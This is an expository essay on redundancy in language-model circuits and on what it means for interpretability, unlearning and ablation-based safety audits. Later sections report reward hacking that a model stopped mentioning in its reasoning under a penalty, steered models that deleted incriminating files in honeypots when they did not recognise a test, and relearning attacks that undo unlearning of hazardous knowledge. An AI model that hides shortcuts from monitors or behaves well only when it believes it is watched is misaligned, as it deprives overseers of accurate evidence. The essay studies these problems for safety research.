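The three edges seem hard to replace as a group. When Chen and colleagues removed all three from the IOI circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they barred a new search from using them, it found no circuit that scored above 80%. They could avoid all three only by splitting the task by the order of the names. The right name comes first in half the prompts, as in "Mary and John … John gave a drink to", and second in the other half. For each half separately, the search found sparse circuits that worked well without the three edges.

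These circuits may have solved an easier task. If the right name always comes first, a circuit can score 100% by choosing the first name, without detecting which name is repeated. On the full mixture, that rule would score 50%. Testing each circuit on prompts with the other name order would show whether it uses such a shortcut.

### Different edges, same computation

When a search finds several circuits for one task, they may come from several mechanisms or be different descriptions of the same one. Geneticists face a similar problem in debates over soft sweeps, where several haplotypes may come from several mutations or from a single mutation after recombination changed the DNA around it.

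Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to test for the second possibility. They ran it on five Pythia models, using three fresh samples of prompts for each of four word-frequency ranges and one natural mixture, which gave 75 copying circuits.

The search was unstable even when the word frequencies stayed the same. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for a given condition. Yet the circuits were interchangeable. Averaged over each model, a circuit's accuracy on data from another sample was 0.990 to 1.017 times its accuracy on data from its own sample.

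Some edges appeared in only one of the five conditions and might have been specific to words of that frequency. Alone, these edges scored 0%. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the core that all conditions shared, accuracy on the other conditions improved by 81% to 97% as much as it did on the condition the edges came from. The researchers also swapped each model's internal state at the final position between prompts with common and rare words. In the four larger models, the answer matched the prompt the state came from at least 94% of the time.

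To check whether these tests can detect separate mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran them on the six small transformers in which ablation had already confirmed separate mechanisms for copying and for memorised answers. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% on average, compared with 21% for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests therefore distinguished the mechanisms in a clear case, although these transformers had only four layers and the researchers had designed the task to require two mechanisms.

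The complement argument applies to the 75 circuits too. Removing a circuit reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of them, and for each of the other six the model got at most one of 225 prompts right. None of the circuits had a spare that could keep the model copying. However, the circuits overlapped, so removing one also damaged many of the others.

Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why searches may disagree. The search may be unstable, one mechanism may contain several sufficient subsets, or the model may have several independent routes. Their results directly support the first two and are compatible with the third. They note that specific evidence of independent routes would require removing several circuits in a targeted way.

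They also identified a scoring practice that makes circuits look better than they are. When scoring a circuit, many researchers keep every outgoing edge of its components, including edges that the search excluded. This raised the accuracy of the shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points. A circuit that relies this much on excluded edges is poor evidence of an independent mechanism.

In very small networks, researchers can check every possible circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then found 25 exact interpretations of the units' activity as logic gates. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 places in the network where one or the other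 fitted perfectly.

Méloux and colleagues describe this as a failure of identifiability, a term from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if only one candidate meets the standards for a valid explanation, but more than one circuit can meet the usual standards in circuit research.

Most of the 85 circuits must be overlapping variations on a few routes rather than independent mechanisms. Only three connections lead from the network's last hidden layer to its single output, and every circuit needs at least one of them, so at most three circuits could avoid sharing a connection with one another.

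### One circuit can contain two mechanisms

A search can also find too few circuits. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed prompts from two tasks, addition and entity binding, and searched for a single circuit. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and must then name the object in one of them. The table gives the faithfulness of the circuits they found in Llama-3.1-8B, where 1 means a circuit matches the full model.

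| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits do badly on each other's prompts, so they are different mechanisms. Yet the mixture of the two tasks gives one circuit that does well on both. It shares 15% of its edges with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit and 28% with both. A researcher who did not know that the data contained two tasks would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

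A circuit found for one version of a task may not work on another version. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks by changing features such as sentence structure or the number of people mentioned, and compared circuits for 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant. In 86, only one did, and in 7, neither did. For example, a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B for retrieving the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93, which fell to 0.27 when the question was about the eighth item.

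When neither circuit works on the other's prompts, the model probably has separate mechanisms for separate inputs rather than redundant ones. The 86 pairs are harder to interpret because one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap.

Structural overlap is a poor guide to which case applies. The pairs that failed in both directions had a median overlap of 0.45, compared with 0.54 for those that worked in both. Bayat Makou and colleagues' interchangeable circuits overlapped even less, at 0.37 between conditions in the largest Pythia model. The two studies used different tasks and search methods, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but no single overlap threshold would classify both sets correctly.

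Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found another reason to distrust overlap. In their study of six tasks in five models, the choice of attribution method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. The two methods they used produced circuits for the same task with an average overlap of only 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

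Li and Subramani also tested whether removing a task's own circuit harms that task more than removing another task's circuit does. With the more widely used of the two methods, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points for circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers. Most of these circuits contained the same MLP layers, which the model needs for almost everything.

This weakens any argument from a failed complement, including the one about A and B. If setting A's 1,158 edges to zero damages GPT-2 in general, the loss of the IOI task is weak evidence about whether B is a spare. A fair control would remove a similar number of edges that matter for another task. In a related control, Punzo and colleagues removed other sets of 20 highly ranked connections, which did much less damage.

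### Could the search itself build the circuit?

Training a mask chooses which of a network's weights to use without changing them, and this can create an ability that the original network lacked.

The clearest evidence comes from untrained networks. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes an image recognition experiment by Zhou and colleagues. They gave each random weight an adjustable probability of being kept and trained only those probabilities. The resulting subnetworks classified 65.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while guessing among the ten classes would score 10%. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021) applied the same idea to transformers. Because these random weights were never trained, the search for a subnetwork must have assembled the mechanism for the task.

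This suggests repeating the search on a model with random weights as a control for any circuit found with learned masks. *Break It Down* (2023) includes such a control in a study of whether networks divide tasks into parts. If the search also succeeded on random weights, its success on the trained model would not be evidence of what that model had learned. Chen and colleagues do not report this comparison for GPT-2, so part of the accuracy of some of their 20 circuits could come from the mask.

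The objection is probably weaker for GPT-2 than for the image networks. Chen and colleagues could switch only 32,500 edges on or off, which gives a search much less freedom than choosing among individual weights. They also found varying circuits with ACDC and attribution, neither of which trains a mask.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases where other standard methods, including circuit discovery, found plausible explanations in random networks. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which a standard analysis appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. The paper recommends testing every finding against a suitable null model, such as the same network with random weights or a partly trained version. It also argues that redundancy makes explanations too easy to find, because several different explanations can each correctly identify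 something sufficient for the behaviour, and it recommends more targeted interventions to address this.

### Whether each neuron has one job

Two recent studies address whether individual neurons have more than one job, which is a separate question from redundancy. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

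These studies examine how many functions a neuron has. That doesn't settle whether a network is redundant, because several neurons or circuits could perform the same function even if each neuron had only one.

Li and Subramani's results for neurons do not settle the question either. Removing a task's own neurons harmed performance on that task much more than removing another task's neurons. But the important neurons varied between prompts, and those that mattered on at least half of a task's prompts typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one prompt. The others could be backups for each other, or each could handle particular words.

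### What each test can show

Running a circuit alone tests whether it can produce the behaviour by itself, but only removing it from the full model tests whether the behaviour survives without it. The table lists the main tests and what each can show about redundancy.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Run one circuit with everything else off | The circuit is sufficient | Whether the full model uses it, or could fall back on it |
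| Repeat the search with new seeds, prompts or settings | How many solutions the search has | Whether they are separate mechanisms |
| Repeat the search on random weights | Whether the search can build a circuit itself | How many mechanisms the trained model has |
| Test each circuit on the other's prompts | Whether the circuits handle the same inputs | Whether one can replace the other after a loss |
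| Remove one circuit | If the behaviour survives, something else supports it | If it fails, whether the cause is a shared edge, general damage or the lack of a spare |
| Remove only the edges that one circuit does not share with the other | Whether the second circuit works in the full model without the rest of the first | Whether the shared edges have a spare |
| Remove two circuits separately and together | Redundancy, if the joint loss is much larger than the two separate losses combined | Whether both are active normally or one is only a backup |
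| Remove a circuit and search again | Whether a compact second circuit remains | Whether a thinly spread mechanism remains, or single steps have backups |
| Remove one component and measure the others again | Which components compensate at that step | Whether the whole route has a spare |

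## Unlearning when a behaviour may have several sources

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses a chosen piece of knowledge or ability. When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can train the model further, so the loss has to last. Researchers therefore run relearning tests, in which they retrain the edited model on some of the unwanted material and measure how much of the ability returns.

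It often returns quickly. A surviving second mechanism would explain this, but there are other explanations, and they have different remedies.

### How the main methods work

Ordinary training lowers the loss on a text. Gradient ascent reverses the steps and raises the loss on the text that the model should forget. Used alone, it soon damages the model's other abilities, so researchers usually combine it with ordinary training on text that the model should still handle:

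loss = −(loss on unwanted text) + α × (loss on other text)

The constant α sets how strongly the second term protects the rest of the model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler variant in which the push weakens as the unwanted text becomes improbable.

This formula depends only on the model's output. Gradient ascent could remove the mechanism behind a dangerous answer, or it could strengthen a later component that cancels the mechanism's effect. The loss on the unwanted text would be the same either way, and strengthening the later component may require much smaller changes to the weights.

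Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on the model's activations instead. RMU trains the model so that unwanted text pushes the activations at a chosen layer towards a random direction. Later layers then receive noise in place of information about the topic. On other text, RMU trains the model to keep the activations at the chosen layer as they were.

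But the weights of later layers don't affect earlier activations, so this training leaves whatever those weights store unchanged. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that simple classifiers recover little of the unlearned knowledge from an RMU model's activations, yet carefully designed prompts can still extract it.

A third approach is to find the components that hold a fact and edit only those. One way to find them is causal tracing, a form of denoising. The researcher adds random noise to the subject's name in a prompt so that the model can no longer answer, then restores one activation at a time to see which one brings the answer back. The researcher then edits the weights of an MLP layer near that point so that, for example, the model completes "The Louvre is in" with "Rome".

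In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether locating a fact in a model helps with editing it. They found that causal tracing gave almost no information about which layer would be best to edit, and that they could change a fact by editing layers where tracing did not place it. Causal tracing is a denoising method, so it finds activations that are sufficient to restore an answer. An edit only has to outweigh the old answer, which it can do from many places, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the old fact is gone.

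Phillip Guo and colleagues had more success in 2024 by choosing components according to what they do. In factual recall, some components look up a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, and later ones carry it to the output. Unlearning restricted to the lookup components held up better when the question format changed and when the researchers tried to retrain the model. A plausible reason is that several later routes use the result of the same lookup, so damaging it would block them all.

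### Three explanations for the return

Knowledge that returns after unlearning could have come from three sources:

- **A surviving copy.** Another mechanism also held the knowledge, and the unlearning left it in place.
- **Suppression.** The original mechanism is still there, but the unlearning blocked its effect on the output. Retraining removes the block.
- **Rebuilding.** The mechanism is gone, but the model learns the knowledge again quickly because it still knows a lot about related things.

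A test with arbitrary facts can separate them. Suppose a model has unlearned the years of a thousand events, and no year can be worked out from the others. A researcher retrains the model on 800 of the years and tests it on the other 200, then repeats the experiment with the components that originally held the facts switched off throughout.

| Explanation | Do the other 200 years return? | Do they return with the original components off? |
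|---|---|---|
| Surviving copy | Yes | Yes |
| Suppression | Yes | No |
| Rebuilding | No | No |

If the model has to relearn the information from scratch, it can recover only the 800 years it is retrained on. If it also recovers the other 200, the information must still have been in its weights. If it recovers those 200 with the original components switched off, the information must also have been stored outside those components.

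The second half of the test is harder to carry out. Any original components the researcher misses will look like a copy. If the copy depends on a component the researcher switches off, it will fail too, and the result will look like suppression.

Skills need a different comparison, because examples of multiplication can teach a model to multiply numbers it has not seen. The researcher can instead train both the unlearned model and one that never had the skill, and compare how fast they learn it. If the unlearned model has to rebuild the skill, both should learn at about the same speed, provided they start with equal knowledge of related things. If a copy of the skill survived, or the skill was only suppressed, the unlearned model should learn faster.

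The timing of the behaviour's return also helps show whether another copy was active. An intact copy that was already active would keep the behaviour going immediately after the edit, as backup heads do in self-repair. If the behaviour disappears and returns only after retraining, any other copy must have been inactive, too weak to produce the behaviour alone, or suppressed by the unlearning too.

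Gradient ascent on unwanted text pushes against every route that contributes to that output, so it is unlikely to leave an active copy of the behaviour untouched. It can miss a route that the text never activates. Deeb and Roger cite earlier work in which changing the format of the questions was enough to recover supposedly unlearned knowledge. Deleting located components is riskier, because it does not affect any route that the search missed.

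### Facts that return without being taught

Deeb and Roger ran the first half of this test. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn several sets of facts, including the years of twentieth-century events. They used three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent with a protective term, and training on random wrong answers. They kept only settings that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%. Each set of facts was divided into five groups of 157 questions. After the unlearning, they retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth.

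For knowledge from the original training, accuracy on the fifth group always returned to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. Guessing accounts for part of this, because the questions were multiple choice with four options. But if the original model scored 70%, for example, a recovery of 88% would mean a score of 62%, compared with 25% from guessing, so most of the knowledge would still have returned.

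Even when Deeb and Roger applied the unlearning method RMU so strongly that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining restored much of the knowledge about years.

This rules out rebuilding as the main explanation, as long as the groups were independent. Deeb and Roger checked their independence most carefully with invented birthdays, which they had to teach the model first. A model that had not been taught the birthdays was then trained on four groups and scored at most 31.2% on the fifth, not far above guessing.

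The birthdays also gave a different result from the other facts. They largely returned after RMU, but after the other two methods recovery was below 35%, close to chance. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Another possibility, which the experiment does not test, is that the original training stored each fact in several ways because it appeared in many documents, while fine-tuning stored each birthday only once.

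The 88% figure fits both suppression and a surviving copy. Deeb and Roger also built a case where they knew the cause was suppression. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy, and then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the unwanted birthdays to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. Suppression can therefore produce the pattern seen with ordinary facts.

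The test can also miss knowledge that is still in the model. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others. The test can therefore show that a fact was never removed, but it can't confirm removal.

Other evidence against rebuilding comes from fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless tasks partly undid unlearning, although those tasks contained nothing from which a model could relearn the removed facts. The paper adds that the reason unlearning is so vulnerable "remains poorly understood".

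The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes one likely reason. NPO leaves the model in a sharp minimum, where the loss curves steeply, so a small change to the weights is enough to reverse the unlearning. This fits well with the mechanism being suppressed rather than removed, because a small change could easily upset the balance between a mechanism and whatever opposes it but would be unlikely to rebuild a mechanism that no longer existed.

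### Skills that return faster than a new model learns them

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) compared unlearned skills with skills a model had never had. They trained one model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's output on text in both languages, until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. Judged by its output, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean almost perfectly.

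Lee and colleagues then retrained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned much faster. The same happened in models meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

A third model started from random weights and learned to imitate the English-only model in the same way. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from its old weights. The advantage cannot have come from rebuilding Korean from English, since all three models knew English.

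The old weights may have retained a suppressed Korean mechanism, a second copy, or only useful parts, such as representations of Korean words. Lee and colleagues did not look for the components that carried Korean before and after retraining, so their result does not show which of these remained.

In 2024, Michelle Lo, Shay Cohen and Fazl Barez removed the neurons most closely associated with a concept from models and retrained the models, which quickly recovered their performance. The concept had moved to other neurons, including some in earlier layers and some that had already responded to similar concepts.

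This is the best evidence among these studies for rebuilding from related knowledge. But the neurons that took over may already have held a weak version of the concept, which would make them partial copies. To test this, researchers would need to ablate both groups of neurons in the original model, separately and together.

Retraining restored much of the behaviour removed by Orgad and colleagues' edit and by Proud and Fram's, so both edits leave similar questions open. If the parameters that Orgad and colleagues deleted were held at zero during retraining, the result would show whether the model needs them to recover the behaviour.

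Suppression best explains the results of gradient ascent and RMU, because these methods can work without dismantling anything and the knowledge returns with little or no teaching. Surviving copies are a more serious concern when researchers delete components they have located. None of these studies shows that a complete second circuit caused the knowledge to return.

### Making relearning slower

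Many researchers have tried to make unlearning withstand retraining. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports results on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. After unlearning with NPO, the language model Zephyr-7B scored 26%, about the same as guessing. Three passes through the retraining data raised the score to 51%. In a separate comparison, after retraining on only 60 samples, the model scored 63% with NPO alone and 36% with NPO combined with BECON, the paper's own method.

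This large improvement does not show that BECON removed more knowledge, because a method can also resist relearning by making the model harder to train. Deeb and Roger tested an earlier method of this kind, RepNoise, which adds noise to the representations of harmful text. After trying many training settings, they found some that restored as much accuracy as fine-tuning the original model did. BECON would need a similarly thorough test, with some facts left out of the retraining data.

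A model that never learned the material provides a better standard. It has no original mechanism that unlearning could merely suppress and no copy that unlearning could miss, so it must learn the material from scratch. If an unlearned model relearns the material faster than this model learns it, the unlearned model must have kept something useful.

### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to produce such a model is to leave the material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with weapons-related biology. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their simplest filter discarded any document with at least two terms from a list. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% of those in a shorter final stage.

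A more selective version passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept those that looked harmless. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models resisted retraining for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with existing safeguards added after training could withstand. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the amount of text the models originally trained on.

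Filtering removes knowledge but not the ability to use it. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt, the filtered models could use it. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's activations on harmful text helped against this, but no defence they tested withstood retraining combined with information supplied in the prompt.

Filtering works less well when a skill depends on other skills that the developer wants to keep. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

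The model may have built most of its hacking ability from general programming knowledge, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. The filter may also have missed relevant material, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much each contributed. But if programming knowledge is the main source, the model would still be good at hacking even if every document about hacking were removed.

### Distilling into a fresh model

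Filtering requires a new training run and a label for every document. Distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher), avoids the labelling. Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to a model, then distilled it into a student with random starting weights.

The student learned the skills that the teacher still displayed, but it relearned the unwanted ones much more slowly than the teacher did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. This is because a suppressed mechanism or dormant copy in the teacher has little effect on its outputs, so gradient descent can train the student to match those outputs with almost no pressure to build either one. Distillation can therefore remove several hidden sources of a behaviour without anyone having to find them.

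The result depends on how good the teacher is. On arithmetic, RMU left a teacher with 62% accuracy on the wanted operations and 6.8% on the unwanted ones. A method that makes the model maximally uncertain about unwanted text did better on both, with 80% and 1.3%. Students of the RMU teacher were less resistant to relearning.

Training a student from nothing is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They call this method UNDO. It changes every weight as follows:

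new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random noise

Here α determines how much of the old model is lost, and β sets the size of the noise. With α at 0, nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1, the student starts from completely random weights. Distillation then restores the abilities the teacher displays. Larger values of α made relearning slower, but distillation required more compute.

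At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% as much computation and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

The results on a more realistic task were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, to remove knowledge of biological and cyber threats. They shrank every weight by a quarter without adding noise, then repaired the model with 0.015% as much data as it was originally trained on. UNDO slowed relearning but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 4.88% on average. Other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suggest that the results were weaker because the repair was short.

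### Choosing where the knowledge goes

Researchers can also decide during training which components will hold a skill, so that they know what to remove afterwards. Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed this method, called gradient routing, in 2024. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) develops a version called selective gradient masking, which reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the unwanted topic.

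The method treats three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as unwanted can update only the reserved components.
- Some of the text labelled as wanted passes through the model with the reserved components switched off, so that other abilities do not come to depend on them.
- The remaining text, which may include unwanted material that nobody labelled, updates the whole model.

After training, the researchers set the reserved components to zero.

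Unlabelled text could still build a second mechanism elsewhere in the model. Shilov and colleagues measured how much this happened in a model of 64 million parameters that was supposed to lose Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved components, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This leak into the rest of the model was smaller in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

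The gradient measurements help to explain this, because they show that Spanish text mainly changed the reserved components even when it had no label. This may be because the labelled text gives those components a head start on Spanish in the race between parallel paths. Here, gradient descent's tendency to concentrate a task helps the researchers.

Shilov and colleagues also trained models of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. They retrained the finished model on a mixture that included biology and measured how long it took to match a model trained on everything. For comparison, they used a weak filter that removed only biology articles from the training data, and a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental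 topics.

| Method | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

By this measure, selective gradient masking left no more usable biology knowledge than strict filtering did. It also kept more of the model's knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment, but it needed 5–6% more computation to reach the same performance on general topics.

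The model may resist relearning partly because it is slightly weaker on general topics. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model that they had trained for less time, so that both were equally good on general topics. The two relearned biology at a similar rate in the later stages. The models were also too small for meaningful scores on tests of dangerous abilities. The results therefore support the principle but do not show that the method works in a large commercial model.

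### Shortcuts that a model stops mentioning

A training accident at Google shows how a behaviour can seem to disappear while the model continues it. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. During training they sometimes take shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task, known as reward hacking. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (October 2026) described a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for these shortcuts to the written reasoning.

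Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small run in which a penalty applied to the model's reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. Over the run, the share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model continued to mention its hacks about as often as before.

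If the signs in the solutions reflect the actual number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. A developer who counted hacking words would have concluded that hacking was declining.

Google's figures describe the model's text and solutions, not the components that produced them. They therefore do not show that the model had separate circuits for open and silent hacking, or that the penalty weakened the first and strengthened the second. Taking a shortcut and writing about it are different behaviours, and the same mechanism could take the shortcut in both cases. The penalty would then have changed only what the model writes.

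Researchers could test for two circuits by finding the components that the model needs for hacks it mentions, ablating them, and checking whether it still commits hacks it doesn't mention on the same tasks. If both kinds stopped, they would depend on at least one common component. If only the mentioned hacks stopped, that would be some evidence of separate mechanisms, unless the ablation had only stopped the model from mentioning its hacks.

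## Ablation as a safety test and as a repair

Safety researchers remove parts of a model either to test whether the model relies on them or to stop something the model does. Redundancy can give false reassurance in both cases. A component may seem to play no role because a backup took over when it was removed, and a behaviour that disappears on the test prompts may return on others through a second mechanism.

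Ablation also needs more evidence as a repair than as a safety test. One ablation that changes the behaviour is enough to show that the behaviour depends on the ablated component, but a repair has to block the behaviour on every input users might supply.

### What single ablations miss

The table shows how many experiments it would take to remove every attention head in the smallest GPT-2, every pair and every triple.

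| Heads removed at once | Experiments | Time at one second each |
|---|---|---|
| One | 144 | 2.4 minutes |
| Two | 10,296 | 2.9 hours |
| Three | 487,344 | 5.6 days |

In a model with 5,000 heads, testing every pair would take about 145 days at the same speed, and testing every triple would take about 660 years. Nobody can test every combination in a large model, so auditors have to choose which ones to test.

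They would look for pairs with a large interaction, which is the effect of removing both components minus the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 60% of an auditor's prompts, and removing components A and B together lowers this to 10%. That fall of 50 percentage points could happen in two ways.

| | A and B can replace each other | A and B add up |
|---|---|---|
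| Fall after removing A | 2 points | 20 points |
| Fall after removing B | 3 points | 30 points |
| Fall after removing both | 50 points | 50 points |
| Interaction | 45 points | 0 |

If the effects of two components add up, ablating each one separately accounts for the whole drop caused by removing both. If one component is a spare for the other, single ablations account for only 5 points of a 50-point drop, and an auditor who ran no other tests would report that neither component matters much. Single ablations also made each of three edges in GPT-2 look dispensable, although removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%.

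Interactions are harder to measure than single effects because they combine four rates: the intact model's, the rate without A, the rate without B and the rate without both. With 100 prompts, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. If the four errors are independent, the interaction's standard error is about 10 points. An auditor who scanned all 10,296 pairs with a 1% false alarm rate would expect about 103 false alarms, so any pair that stands out needs a second test on fresh prompts.

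Starting from suspected heads, as Gong and colleagues did, takes fewer experiments. Removing one suspect and then testing the other 143 heads takes 143 experiments, so ten suspects take at most 1,430. This finds any single head that backs up a suspect, but it misses pairs in which the auditor suspected neither head. The auditor is likely to miss both when either one alone is enough to produce the behaviour.

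### Suppressing signs of a test

Auditors of commercial models rarely remove individual heads. They use such interventions mainly on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every test and still misbehave in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested that the results seemed unreliable.

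One response is to suppress the model's internal representation of "this is a test" and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Researchers usually do this by activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations or subtracts one while the model runs. Steering is not quite the same as ablation. If h is an activation and v is a direction of length 1, then

ablation: new h = h − (amount of h along v) × v

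steering: new h = h − λ × v

where λ is a strength that the researcher chooses. If h extends 3 units along v, ablation leaves 0. Steering with λ = 5 leaves −2, so it also pushes the model towards the opposite of whatever v represents. A change in behaviour could then come from the loss of one idea or from the addition of another.

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's report on its tests of the 2025 model, describes such an experiment. Anthropic steered against 14 vectors, one at a time. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into directions researchers can label, for example as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between the model's activations on paired prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described an assistant being tested and the second described an assistant talking with a user.

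The main test set was 100 honeypots, scenarios that seem to give the model a chance to misbehave unnoticed. In one, the model could delete incriminating files during a maintenance window.

| Test | Answers that mention a test | Misaligned, normal model | Misaligned, steered model | Misaligned, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | about 11% |
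| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

Steering against ten random features of the same size produced no misaligned actions on the honeypots, so disturbing the model is not enough to cause them. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests.

The size of the effect is uncertain. With 100 prompts, an observed rate of 8% or 9% is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 16%. It was also the highest of 14 results, so it is likely an overestimate for that vector. Anthropic tuned the steering strength by hand, because weak steering did nothing and strong steering made the output incoherent. In one transcript, the steered model deleted the files without the reasoning that normally precedes such an action, and Anthropic considered that the steering might simply have impaired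 its reasoning.

Redundancy also makes ablation results harder to interpret. On the financial crimes test, the steered model never misbehaved. Its good behaviour may not depend on recognising tests, or the model may have several representations of being tested, so that the others still worked whenever Anthropic suppressed one. Suppressing one vector at a time cannot distinguish these explanations. On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often, so nothing fully compensated for the loss of any one of them in that behaviour. But this does not show how the model would have acted if Anthropic had suppressed several together.

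For Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in April 2026, Anthropic used three vectors, which represented recognising tests, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. It made better controls this time, from pairs of sentences with a similar structure but no bearing on safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Steering against the three vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model. Deception hardly increased, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic tested an early version of the model and steered at about the highest strength that kept its output normal, so it could have missed a stronger dependence on these vectors.

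The same system card gives a reason to doubt that a few vectors capture all of a model's evaluation awareness. Anthropic measured awareness with a probe built from paired prompts and with a tool that describes activations in words, and the two measurements agreed only weakly. If the two methods detect partly different representations, steering against vectors built from paired prompts may leave some of them intact.

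Later audits have relied more on reading activations than on suppressing them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 compares probes with the model's ratings, given in reply to a follow-up question, of how likely each transcript was to be a test. The probes could not tell real coding sessions from scenarios derived from them. The model's ratings could, but they failed on invented scenarios run in a real coding environment, where the probes did better.

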